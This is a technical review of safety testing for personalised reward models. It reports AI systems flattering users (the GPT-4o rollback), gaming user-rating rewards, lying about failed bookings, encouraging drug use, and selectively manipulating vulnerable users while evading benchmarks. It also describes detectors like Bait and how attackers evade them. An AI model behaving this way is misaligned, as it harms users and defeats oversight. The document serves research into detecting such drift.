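Suppose the population model scores an answer with a table, A, well above one in plain sentences, B. Early on, the screen-reader user's model scores A at 1.0 and B at 1.6, with an uncertainty of 0.5 for each. With β = 2, the intervals are 0.0 to 2.0 for A and 0.6 to 2.6 for B, so they overlap. The scores imply a 65% chance that the user prefers B, but anything from 20% to 93% is plausible. The disagreement rate counts this pair as a reversal, even though the user may well agree with the population model.

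On another pair, after many more comparisons, the user's model scores the table at 0.5 and the plain answer at 2.5, with an uncertainty of 0.3 for each. The intervals, −0.1 to 1.1 and 1.9 to 3.1, don't overlap. The predicted chance that the user prefers the plain answer is 88%, with a plausible range of 69% to 96%. If the population model confidently scores the table higher here too, the divergence is probably real, though it isn't harmful.

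The overlap test is conservative. In the first example, it requires a gap of at least 2. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the gap has a standard deviation of 0.71, so a gap of 1.4 would be two standard deviations from zero. With an interval for the gap itself, fewer pairs would need more data.

Xu and colleagues provide evidence that gating works for general reward models. On two public benchmarks, their model's accuracy fell as its uncertainty rose. Sending the most uncertain pairs to a stronger language model for judgement improved accuracy more than sending the same number of random pairs. For a personal preference, the user has to judge instead of the stronger model.

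They also separate uncertainty that more data can reduce from randomness in people's choices. If a user is nearly indifferent between two answers, the model can estimate very precisely that the reward gap is near zero, and further questions about that pair are wasted.

In the earlier example, a user's model and the population model ranked 40 of 200 held-out pairs in opposite orders. If both models are confident on 12 of those pairs, the 20% disagreement rate splits into 6% confident disagreement and 14% unresolved disagreement. The provider should ask the user about the unresolved pairs on which the user's model is most uncertain.

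The assistant can rely less on uncertain rewards. Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 small language models in the ordinary way and another 80 that were kept closer to the original model wherever the ten reward heads disagreed. Average rewards were similar, but 29% of the first group ended up worse than the original model, compared with 5% of the second. The improvement was much smaller in some of their other set-ups.

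The gate shouldn't apply to safety tests, because an uncertain reward can still steer the assistant towards a dangerous answer.

### Rarer languages and subjects

People who write in rarer languages or about rarer subjects will get high out-of-distribution scores more often. In LeVine and colleagues' test, a threshold that flagged 5% of English pairs flagged 40% of fully translated ones. It flagged 29% when only the source text was in another language, although accuracy had fallen by just two points. The test used French, Spanish and German, so the imbalance could well be worse for less widely used languages such as Basque or Yoruba.

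The objection rules out counting a high score as evidence of drift, because that would produce more false alarms for some groups than for others. When the score is used as a gate, a high score instead stops the provider from acting on disagreement it can't interpret. But users with high scores may then have to answer more questions, and real drift in their models may take longer to confirm.

The provider can reduce this burden by distinguishing the causes of uncertainty. If the prompt is unfamiliar but the user's own weights are well determined, the provider can fix this by collecting more population data in that language or on that subject. Only uncertainty about the user's weights justifies asking that user for more comparisons.

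Intervals that are right on average can still be wrong too often for these users. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) use held-out data to set the width of their intervals so that they contain a chosen share of true rewards. With a finite sample, they guarantee that share only on average over all inputs. Intervals with 90% coverage overall could cover 95% of cases for nine tenths of users and only 45% for the rest. Pan and colleagues prove coverage for nearly every individual input only in the limit of unlimited data, and only if the model learns the true distribution of rewards. The provider should therefore measure coverage separately for each language and major subject before relying on the gate there.

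## Tests on safety and other policy-relevant categories

A disagreement rate measured on ordinary traffic barely rises when a user's model goes wrong on a rare subject. Suppose 1,000 held-out pairs include 10 about self-harm, and the user's model ranks the more dangerous answer first in 8 of them. Those reversals add only 0.8 percentage points to the disagreement rate, which is less than its standard error (about 1.3 points if the true rate is 20%).

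Averaging over several kinds of harm can also hide a change. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, sent harmful requests in eight categories to assistants that remember past conversations, with and without the harmless memories of ten invented users. Overall, one assistant built on GPT-4o-mini complied with 23.1% of the requests without memories and 26.8% with them. But its compliance rose from 6.0% to 14.2% for financial requests, barely changed for abuse and fell for privacy. When the researchers added harmless conversations on one theme, such as depression or money trouble, compliance rose mainly in the categories closest to that theme and stayed level or fell elsewhere.

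These assistants read the memories as text, and the experiment involved no personalised reward models. If reward models behave similarly, the category most at risk will often be the one closest to what the user talks about, and an average over eight categories would understate the change in that category.

### Probe pairs and reversals

For each policy-relevant category, a category test uses a fixed set of probe pairs with an agreed order and takes four steps:

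1. Score every pair with the population model and the user's model, and record the score gaps.
2. For each category, count the pairs that the population model ranks correctly and the user's model reverses.
3. Count the opposite changes, where the user's model corrects a mistake by the population model.
4. Compare both counts with what noise alone produces.

Suppose the self-harm category has 40 pairs and the population model ranks 37 correctly. The user's model reverses 5 of those and corrects 1 of the other 3. If harmful and corrective changes were equally likely, at least five of six would be harmful about 11% of the time, but noise usually causes more harmful changes because there are 37 correct rankings to reverse and only 3 wrong ones to correct. The null distribution therefore has to come from refitted models, and the number of reversals that should trigger action depends on that distribution.

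Finding no reversals in 40 pairs does not rule out a true reversal rate of about 7% on similar prompts.

Score gaps can give an earlier warning than reversals. In a shared-basis model, the user's deviation changes the score gap between the dangerous and safe answers by h·Vd_u, where h is the dangerous answer's embedding minus the safe one's. Suppose that on one probe pair the dangerous answer's two partial scores differ from the safe answer's by (−1.5, 0.5). With population weights (1.0, 0.5), the gap is −1.25, so the population model gives the safe answer a 78% chance of being preferred. For the earlier user with deviation (−0.4, 0.6), the gap shrinks to −0.35 and the chance falls to 59%, so the safe answer still ranks first, but by a much smaller margin.

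For a user with the opposite deviation, (0.4, −0.6), the gap grows to −2.15 and the safe answer's chance rises to 90%. Both users are 0.72 from the population model, and a covariance-weighted distance would also be the same for both. Only the sign of the change in the probe pair's gap shows which user's model has become less safe and which has become stricter.

### Choosing the pairs

The two answers in a pair should differ in safety and in as little else as possible. If the safe answer about self-harm is a bulleted list of helplines and the dangerous one is plain prose, the screen-reader user's model may reverse the pair because of the formatting. The provider can check this by writing each pair twice, with the formats swapped. A reversal in only one version suggests that a preference for plain prose outweighs safety. Such a reversal is still dangerous, but it is no reason to think badly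 of the user, and the remedy is to give safety more weight.

Each category also needs pairs in which the helpful answer is the right one, such as a pair of answers to a question about storing medicines away from children. Otherwise a model that rewards every refusal would get a perfect score.

Conclusions about a model's safety can depend on which benchmark supplies the prompts. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on school mathematics problems scored as much less harmful than the original on one safety benchmark and more harmful on another. *Reward Auditor* (2025) found a similar dependence in reward models. For some models, one benchmark's safety questions exposed several times as much weakness as another's.

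In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found surprisingly large variation in language models' safety results after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. This is another reason to compare each user's model with its refits, because training noise can affect safety results too.

### Safety losses after fitting one user's preferences

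Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on personalised reward models in *When Personalization Meets Reality*. They compared eight methods on three datasets and also checked whether personalisation damaged abilities that everyone needs. For that check, they took a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning and fine-tuned a separate copy on each user's preferences. They used RewardBench to test the model before and after fine-tuning. RewardBench is a public set of answer pairs covering chat, reasoning and safety, and each pair has an agreed better answer.

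Safety accuracy fell by up to 20%, but the effect depended heavily on the dataset.

| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Users' agreement with the majority | Safety after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated users with opposed tastes | 100% | 51–59% | Substantial loss |
| Personal-LLM | 8 existing reward models acting as users | 87% | 33–93% | Substantial loss |
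| Reddit TL;DR | 5 human annotators | 49% | 81–87% | Largely stable |

Both datasets with large losses are synthetic. The third came from real annotators comparing summaries, and their models lost almost nothing. Dong and colleagues attribute this to how little the annotators disagreed, which left little to personalise. That is plausible, but three datasets can't establish it, because they also differ in subject and in who the users are.

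The comparison also uses the wrong reference for detecting divergence. Dong and colleagues measured the change from the pretrained reward model, so the loss combines the effect of fine-tuning on a dataset with few safety examples and the effect of fitting one user. As Fraser and colleagues note, fine-tuning can weaken a language model's safety even when the data contain nothing harmful. Comparing each user's model with a population model fine-tuned on everyone's choices from the same dataset would separate the two effects. If the population model lost 15% and a user's model lost 20%, only 5 points of the loss would come from fitting that user.

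The study also shows that forbidding divergence could harm minority users, whom Dong and colleagues define as those for whom the majority vote predicts fewer than half of their choices. In Personal-LLM, the majority vote matched user 8 only 33% of the time, and the shared reward model served this user badly. A separate model captured user 8's preferences well, while a method that combined shared and personal training succeeded only partly. Pulling user 8 back towards the population would therefore undo the main benefit of personalisation. With a category test, the provider could keep user 8's model if it passed and intervene only in the categories where it failed.

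The 50% cut-off can miss disagreement between users. In P-SOUPS, no one falls below it, even though every pair divides the users. User 8 is a reward model standing in for a person, so its 33% doesn't show how often real users disagree with the majority that much.

Personalisation can improve safety. In *CASTLE* (2026), a benchmark for educational assistants, language models gave safer answers on average when they had a structured profile of the student. A profile can reveal that a student is vulnerable, whereas a record of choices may reveal only which answers the student liked, so the two kinds of personalisation could easily have opposite effects on safety.

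### Bait's test with planted answers

*Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for a closely related problem. Some companies sell reinforcement learning as a service. The customer supplies the prompts and a reward function, and the company trains the model. A customer can undo the model's safety training by supplying a function that rewards harmful answers. The company can't inspect the function but can see the scores it returns.

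Bait slips a few deliberately harmful answers into each batch that it sends for scoring. By default, 6 of the 24 answers to a prompt are planted. It then calculates the reward divergence:

δ = average reward of planted answers − average reward of the other answers.

If δ is zero or positive, Bait treats the reward function as harmful for that prompt and reverses the sign of the rewards, so that training pushes the model away from harm.

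In the main experiment, one training prompt in five was harmful and the rest came from a harmless task. A judge model scored the trained model's harmfulness at 28.6 without Bait and 6.8 with it, which was close to the score before training. Accuracy on the harmless task didn't fall. With two other harmless tasks, Bait reduced harmfulness substantially but not completely, from 59.4 to 14.5 and from 61.1 to 22.0.

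Bait missed fewer than 10% of harmful batches throughout training, and about 5% on average. It missed about 30% when an attacker knew about the method and tried to evade it. The false alarm rate started as high as 75% and then fell. Early in training, the model failed the harmless task almost every time, so nearly all rewards were zero. As a result, δ was usually zero too, and a δ of zero counts as harmful. These false alarms did little damage because reversing the sign of zero has no effect.

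Huang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the chance of a miss:

2 · exp(−n·b² / 2C²),

where n is the smaller of the numbers of planted and other answers, b is the expected δ under a harmful function, and C is the largest possible reward. With 6 planted answers, an expected δ of 5 and rewards from 0 to 10, the bound is 94%, which is almost no guarantee. With 50 answers of each kind it is 0.4%. The bound suggests that a provider with many probe answers could detect a strong preference for harm very reliably.

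Per-user reward models make part of the problem easier, because the provider runs them and the user can't alter the scores on their way back. The 30% miss rate came from an attacker who could alter scores, so it doesn't apply to them. An attacker who controls only the recorded choices would need another way to evade the test, and nobody seems to have measured how well that would work.

Bait detects functions that reward harm outright, but a user's model may rank nearly every dangerous answer low while preferring the dangerous answer in a few pairs about one subject. Its average δ would then stay well below zero. The provider should instead count these reversals by category and compare δ for the user's model with δ for the population model on the same answers. A rise in δ from −4 to −0.5 also deserves attention, even though Bait would pass the model because δ is still negative.

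When a personalised reward model fails a test in one category, it is better to use the population model in that category and leave the rest of the personal component alone. Bait's response, reversing the sign of the rewards, is also unsuitable for a person, because it would make the assistant produce the tables that the screen-reader user dislikes. Cai and colleagues warn that fitting only a user's past feedback can amplify extreme preferences. They propose two other safeguards: penalties during training that keep personalised rewards within acceptable bounds, and a shared safety model that filters unsafe answers. A filter protects users even when a category test misses something, but the test is still useful because it shows how much the assistant depends on the filter.

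### Which categories should have a rule for everyone

Someone has to decide which preferences count as failures before a category test can be run. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, propose three levels of control. Laws set the outermost bounds, for example on child abuse material and incitement to genocide. Within those bounds, each provider sets its own limits on content that is legal but risky or contested. Users control whatever remains, such as reading level and style. A lower level can't override a higher one.

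*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) divides behaviour by whom it affects. Style, tone and level of detail mainly affect the user, so they are suitable for personalisation. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and content that harms others should stay the same for everyone. A middle category, with cases such as value-laden topics and vulnerable users, needs safeguards.

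The distinction between internal and external effects works well for weapons instructions, which endanger other people, and for formatting choices such as tables, which don't. Self-harm is harder to classify because the person most at risk is the user. Gârbacea's rule for universal treatment also covers content that could harm users, but it does so to protect the user, and the distinction doesn't provide that justification. A user who rewards praise for a business plan is another mixed case, because a warm tone is a matter of taste but a false claim that the plan can't fail is a matter of accuracy. Probe pairs for flattery should therefore keep the tone the same and vary whether the answer is true.

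AI companies' published rules follow a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a framework for model behaviour with a fairly small set of rules that can't be overridden and a larger set of defaults that users can change. In OpenAI's examples, the hard limit should apply when a user asks for help making a bomb, but a user's request to be roasted should generally take priority over the default against abuse. A reward model that learns to favour insults for the second user hasn't drifted harmfully, even though it would fail many standard probe pairs on abuse. The provider should therefore sort probe pairs by whether users may change the rule, as well as by subject.

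The rules for a subject can also depend on the task. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, summarised an earlier version of the rules, which banned sexual content involving minors even when the user supplied the text. The rules allowed the assistant to transform restricted content, such as hazardous information and sensitive personal data, if the user had provided it. A probe pair about restricted content would have to make clear where the material came from.

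Gârbacea argues that personalisation and universal rules are compatible if models adapt only within fixed bounds. In principle, this answers the common objection that millions of different models would be impossible to audit or hold to a shared standard, but someone has to check the bounds. A practical way to check them is to run the same probe pairs on every user's model, since an auditor can compare the results without judging each user's tastes.

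### Inferring a safety consensus from diverse users

A provider might try to learn the universal rules from its users. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, model each person's reward as a personal part plus a shared part:

r(x,y,u) = r_user(x,y,u) + r_share(x,y).

The shared part of the reward is −K for anything unsafe and 0 otherwise. For an agent that takes L steps, if K is more than 2L times the largest personal reward, every user provably prefers every safe course of action to every unsafe one. With unlimited data, a single reward model fitted to everyone learns the same ranking.

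For an assistant that gives one answer, L is 1. Suppose the screen-reader user's preference for plain prose adds 3 to the score of a plain answer and subtracts 3 from the score of a table. A dangerous plain answer then scores 3 − K, where K is the shared penalty, and a safe table scores −3, so the safe table scores higher only if K exceeds 6. The swapped-format probe pairs detect when K is too small and the dangerous answer scores higher because of its format.

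Lin and Brown's second theorem shows that when one group supplies more than a certain share of the data, the pooled model ranks everything exactly as that group does. This threshold depends on the group's preferences and lies between 50% and 99% when there are 100 possible behaviours. In two simulated movement tasks, where the majority supplied ten times as much data as the others, the learned reward still ranked safe behaviour above unsafe but gave too much reward to the majority's favourite behaviour.

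These results support using the population model as a reference for safety even when it represents minority tastes badly. They don't establish that a consensus exists, because the proof assumes that all users share the same strong aversion to the same unsafe behaviour. The attacker doesn't share this aversion, and ordinary people disagree about many borderline cases. Comparisons about safety may also be too rare in everyday use to fit r_share well.

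Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) take a related approach in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, but use demonstrations instead of comparisons. Their method infers shared constraints and individual preferences together from experts who pursue different goals. Either approach could suggest candidates for universal rules, but behaviour that everybody avoids, which might include answering in Latin, isn't necessarily unsafe.

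### Raters who disagree about safety

Critics can object that a provider's categories just reflect the majority's values. If the people who label the probe pairs come mostly from one group, a test of "safety" may penalise everyone else's judgement.

Studies of raters show that the concern is real. DICES-990, a dataset built to study it, contains 990 chatbot conversations. *SimBench* (2025) reports that 173 raters from the United States and India judged them, with about 72 responses per question. Most safety evaluations use far fewer people. If 60% of a population would call an answer unsafe, the majority of a random panel of five will still call it safe 32% of the time. A provider that relies on such panels will order some probe pairs wrongly by chance.

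Larger panels don't remove systematic differences between groups. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) simulated safety reviews of AI-generated images with different pools of raters. Pools of South Asian, Latinx and Black raters flagged 24 to 28 cases of bias that other raters had marked as safe, while White raters missed 17 that non-White raters had flagged. *Just a strange pic* (2025) found that people rated images as less harmful to themselves than to others, and that the gap was larger among White annotators than non-White ones. Both studies used images, so the differences may not be the same size for text, but the findings are a good reason to ask the people whom an answer could harm.

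Raters can also disagree for reasons other than their values. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes mistakes in carrying out the task, unclear rules and real differences in values. A majority vote treats all three alike, although mistakes call for better training of raters, unclear rules need to be clarified, and differences in values call for deliberation about whose view should count.

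To tell them apart, the researchers fit a simple model to each rater's labels. The model represents each text by which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, appear in it, and estimates which ones lead that rater to call a text unsafe. It predicted labels with more than 80% accuracy when the raters were language models. On DICES, it revealed misread instructions, unclear rules and systematic differences between demographic groups. A provider could use the same method to find out why a user's reward model reverses certain probe pairs, though most users will have made too few choices about safety for the provider to fit such a model reliably.

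The objection has several partial answers. A provider can keep the list of universal rules short, which leaves less room for majority taste. It can also publish the rules and let people contest them, which Gârbacea compares to the way legal systems set rules for people with different values. Contesting the rules helps only if minority users have real influence over the outcome, because a majority vote would reproduce the original problem. Kirk and colleagues point out that conventional alignment already relies on guidelines from a few developers and feedback from typically fewer than 100 people, so abandoning personalisation wouldn't make a model's values neutral.

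A provider could also admit a pair to the universal test only if every major group of raters agrees on its order. This would protect users from failing the test over a contested value, but a serious drawback is that it would also exclude a pair if only Black raters recognised one of the answers as racist. Such pairs belong in a second set, where a reversal prompts a review or a question to the user but no automatic correction. The universal test should contain the clearest cases, where an error could cause severe harm.

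### Users who want stricter limits

Some users need protection beyond the minimum safety rules that apply to everyone. In *SafeCRS*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied film and game recommendation requests from people with sensitivities such as a phobia of needles, a history of self-harm or an aversion to gore. They defined 20 such traits for films and used a language model to infer them from real Reddit conversations.

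Each film has a severity from 0 to 3 on five dimensions, including violence and frightening scenes. For each trait, a weighted average of the severities, divided by 3, gives a risk between 0 and 1. Suppose a trait gives violence twice the weight of frightening scenes, and a film scores 2 for violence and 3 for frightening scenes. The risk is (2 × 2 + 1 × 3) / 9 = 0.78, above the study's limit of 0.66. A specific trigger, such as a scene with needles, raises the risk to 1 for users who need to avoid it, even if the film is otherwise mild.

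Of the top five films that GPT-5.2 recommended, 35% broke the user's limits. The researchers trained their own model to respect those limits, and the version that gave the best recommendations broke them 1.2% of the time. Its top ten included 11.1% of the films that people had actually recommended, compared with 13.8% for GPT-5.2. In a check of 50 test cases, human reviewers agreed with the inferred trait 93% of the time, but only 74% of the films that the dataset kept as suitable respected the user's limit. The exact violation rates are therefore uncertain, but this uncertainty can't explain such a large difference between the two models.

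The films that broke these limits were acceptable to most people, so a population model would probably approve of them. Similarly, the diet plan most people prefer may be dangerous for someone recovering from an eating disorder. That user's model should diverge from the population model, and resetting it would remove a protection the user needs. Standard probe pairs can't test this, because their agreed order reflects the population's limits. The provider needs additional pairs based on the user's stated limits, and should ask the user before resetting the component, even when it looks like noise.

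The provider can build this asymmetry into the fitting by requiring, for each universal category, that the user's deviation never increases the reward gap in favour of the dangerous answer (h·Vd_u ≤ 0 for every probe pair). Users could then become stricter than the population but not more permissive. The constraint is linear, so the fit still has a single best solution.

The constraint can remove legitimate preferences if the shared basis has too few partial scores. In the earlier example, the pair with difference (−1.5, 0.5) rules out half of all possible deviations, including (−0.4, 0.6). The nearest permitted deviation is (0.14, 0.42), which reverses the user's taste on the first partial score. If that score measures both safety and something harmless, such as formality, the user loses a legitimate preference. Adding partial scores that separate safety from style would preserve more of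 these preferences.

A stricter model can also fail. If a user with a history of self-harm always rejects answers that mention it, their model may learn to penalise crisis advice along with everything else on the subject. Probe pairs in which the helpful answer is the right one would reveal this, so the provider should run them on both stricter and more permissive models.

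## Evidence from a live release and from simulated users

A category test catches only the failures that someone thought to write probe pairs for. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users, but none of the company's release tests measured flattery.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

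Changes that seem harmless individually could together reverse a ranking. Suppose a balanced answer about a business plan outscores a flattering one by 0.4, and each of two changes reduces that gap by 0.25. Either change alone leaves the balanced answer ahead, but both together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.1. A provider that tested the changes separately and counted only reversed rankings would miss this reversal.

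OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but their instructions didn't mention sycophancy. The company released the model anyway because users had responded well.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had enough evidence to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described widespread reports that ChatGPT praised almost any idea and even supported delusions.

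OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. The episode shows how user feedback can pull a reward away from its purpose while the usual measures look fine, but GPT-4o was one shared model, so this isn't evidence about how per-user models behave.

It does expose a weakness in using the population model as a reference. If the population model has learned to reward flattery, a user's model that rewards it equally shows no divergence. The provider should run probe pairs for flattery on the population model too, and compare the results with the agreed order.

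OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised more personalisation, because a single default can't suit 500 million weekly users. Personalisation is a reasonable response to differences in taste, but sycophancy would be harder to notice if it affected only some users' models.

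### Rewards that predict what users like

OpenAI gave no figures for the effect of its new signal, but Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report figures from a similar experiment at Meta. They trained a shared reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a message with a heart, which happens about once in 1,000 messages. They then trained three versions of the assistant with different weights on this reward and tested each on at least a million live prompts.

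| Weight on the heart reward | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell. Users often leave a heart when a conversation ends, so the assistant learned to end conversations. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

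Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score predicted how often live users reacted with a heart, with a correlation of 0.95. A personal component could likewise predict its user's choices better than any other user's component does and still reward the wrong behaviour.

Users can also approve of conversations that harm them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated classifiers to examine more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with the assistant Claude for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

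When there were signs that the harm had actually happened, ratings depended on the kind of harm. Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs still scored above average. Conversations scored well below average when users had acted against their own values on the assistant's advice, for example by sending messages it had drafted, and many of these users said they regretted it. This is probably because users mark down harm they recognise, so ratings are least useful when the harm is a false belief.

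Severe cases were rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common severe kind, distortion of beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000. The study also can't show how the same users would have rated a better answer, and people who choose to leave ratings may not be typical.

People don't prefer flattery in general, either. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how much answers agreed with the user in three public preference datasets. For each dataset, they took the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which people preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. In the pairs that contributed to this difference, agreement was often appropriate because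 the user was right.

For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, however, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly disfavoured it. Chatbot Arena is probably the better guide here because it collects votes from ordinary users on an open platform, which is closer to how a personalised reward model gets its data.

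### Williams and colleagues' simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran an early controlled simulation of what happens when a developer trains on ratings that users give for the wrong reasons. They built four environments, in each of which harmful behaviour could earn a good rating:

- In therapy conversations, users want support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs.
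- In booking conversations, the booking tool fails, but users can't see the error.
- In advice conversations, users are unsure whether to do something harmful, and a good experience afterwards improves their ratings.
- In political conversations, users like answers that agree with them.

Language models played the users and rated the replies. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest version of the assistant, picked out those with especially good or bad ratings, and trained it to produce more like the good ones and fewer like the bad ones. Their training method learns directly from ratings, so they used no separate reward model.

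The assistant started as a safety-trained model with 8 billion parameters and almost always behaved well at first. Within a few rounds it was encouraging drug use and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded. Problematic behaviour also rose significantly in models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters.

In these runs, every user rewarded the harmful behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore ran a version in which only 2% of users did. The background text for these users hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the text for everyone else suggested independence. The trained assistant encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave the others appropriate advice. It still targeted the 2% when the text didn't call them gullible.

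Training often left scores on public sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks unchanged, even when every user was open to manipulation. When only 2% of users were, the difference from the original model disappeared. The benchmark prompts probably contained none of the cues that identified the vulnerable users, so they never triggered the manipulative behaviour.

The safeguards could also be misleading. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce harm in the therapy environment. When a second language model removed problematic conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them.

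The main limitation is that no real people took part. The researchers acknowledge that the feedback in the advice environment is unrealistic, and real users may give less obvious clues about their vulnerability than the invented backgrounds did. Nobody seems to have replicated the experiment directly.

Williams and colleagues expect adapters for individual users to make the problem worse. That seems plausible, since a shared assistant has to infer from the conversation which users will reward harm, whereas a personal component is already tied to one user. But a personal component is easier to inspect, because the provider can run the same probe pairs on each one without knowing which cues would trigger the behaviour in a shared model.

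### Assistants that use a profile or memories

Several 2026 studies measure assistants that personalise by reading text about the user and have no personal reward model. Their figures can't predict how often a fitted personal component will go wrong, but they show which behaviours to test.

Guo and colleagues used their benchmark, PS-Bench, to test five memory systems on five language models. Adding harmless memories increased average compliance with harmful requests in all 25 combinations. The relative increases ranged from 15.8% to 243.7%, though the largest partly reflects a low starting rate. In percentage points, the increases ranged from 3.7 to 21.9. The largest was for DeepSeek-V3.2, whose compliance rate rose from 9.0% to 30.9%.

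The researchers also reworded harmful requests to suit each invented user's life and way of speaking. Without memories, one of the larger models complied with these about as often as with the standard requests, but with memories it complied much more often. The increase was largest for a bereaved user who relied on the assistant emotionally, and the model complied least often for a user whose conversations were mostly routine. Ten invented users are too few to show who is most at risk, but a provider that tests only standard wording could miss the worst cases.

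A simple reminder not to let personal details justify unsafe requests considerably reduced compliance with them. In one memory system, compliance fell from 28.7% to 19.6%, below the 23.1% rate without memories.

Other failures are not about safety in the usual sense. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave 13 models a user profile, retrieved memories, both or neither. The profile covered ten attributes, including age, health and preferences. Their three measures were:

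- Relevance, a judge model's score for leaving out needless personal details.
- Breadth, the share of options useful to that user that the assistant recommended.
- Independence, a judge model's score for not drifting towards the user's preferences.

The table gives averages over the 13 models, calculated from their individual scores. Higher is better.

| Measure | Neither | Profile only | Memories only | Both |
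|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 100 | 51 | 95 | 54 |
| Breadth | 81 | 43 | 55 | 40 |
| Independence | 87 | 31 | 67 | 25 |

The profile caused most of the harm. When the researchers reversed the profile's stated preference, 94.8% of the answers switched sides. Models also differed widely. Given both kinds of information, GPT-5.4-mini scored 96.5 for relevance and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15.6.

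Asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to consider first whether it needed the personal information raised its relevance score to 91.0. The same step raised GPT-5.4-mini's independence score only from 20.3 to 48.0, whereas it scored 99.5 when it had no information about the user. Removing visible personal details is therefore much easier than removing their influence on the answer.

These large drops are partly a result of how the measures work. A model without a profile has almost no personal details to mention needlessly, so its relevance score is almost certain to be 100. A short answer that lists a user's four best options loses breadth but may still serve that user well. Personalisation is also meant to move answers towards a user's preferences, at least in matters of taste.

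Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a narrower measure, which counts agreement only when the user's claim called for correction or challenge. This measure is better for detecting harmful drift because it doesn't penalise an assistant for respecting a harmless preference. Placing the user's profile directly before the question raised the rate of this agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile changed the rate little, so the increase depended on information about this user, not on having a profile in the prompt.

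### Testing each user's model

An average over users can make severe harm to a few look like a slight decline for everyone. Suppose the models for 2% of users prefer the harmful answer in 60% of probe pairs, and the models for the other 98% do so in 1%. The average is 2.2%, but with 40 pairs per user, the affected models each fail about 24 and the others usually fail none or one.

Such a test takes little compute for shared-basis reward models, because the provider embeds the answers once and can then score them for each additional user with a few multiplications. With adapters deep inside the network, the provider has to run the answers through the network separately for each user, so it might test them only after an update.

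The probe pairs should include answers that users enjoy, such as warm but false praise, needless agreement in a quarrel and advice that hides useful options. Han and colleagues' results suggest looking closely at companionship and relationship support, where the appeal of a cheerful tone was strongest. A reviewer should also read some of the answers that each user's model scores highest, to look for problems that nobody would have thought to write a probe pair for, such as saying goodbye too often.

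*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to check whether a model exploits vulnerability. The researchers gave 15 language models a hidden goal of steering customers towards an option the model wouldn't normally recommend. An airline's assistant, for example, had to promote a $150 voucher over a $420 refund. Of the 15 models, 14 pushed the hidden goal, and 12 used the customer's distress or money worries to do so. The researchers used instructions alone and didn't train the models on users' ratings, so the study is related to Williams and colleagues' experiment but doesn't replicate it.

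To isolate the effect of vulnerability, the researchers wrote each customer message in two versions that differed by one sentence. For example, the customer says money is extremely tight in one version and isn't an issue in the other. They measured how much the hidden goal increased exploitation in each version, then subtracted the second increase from the first. For nine open models, the difference was 10.4 percentage points for money worries and 6.7 for distress. It was negative for customers who said they knew little about the subject, so not every apparent weakness led to more exploitation.

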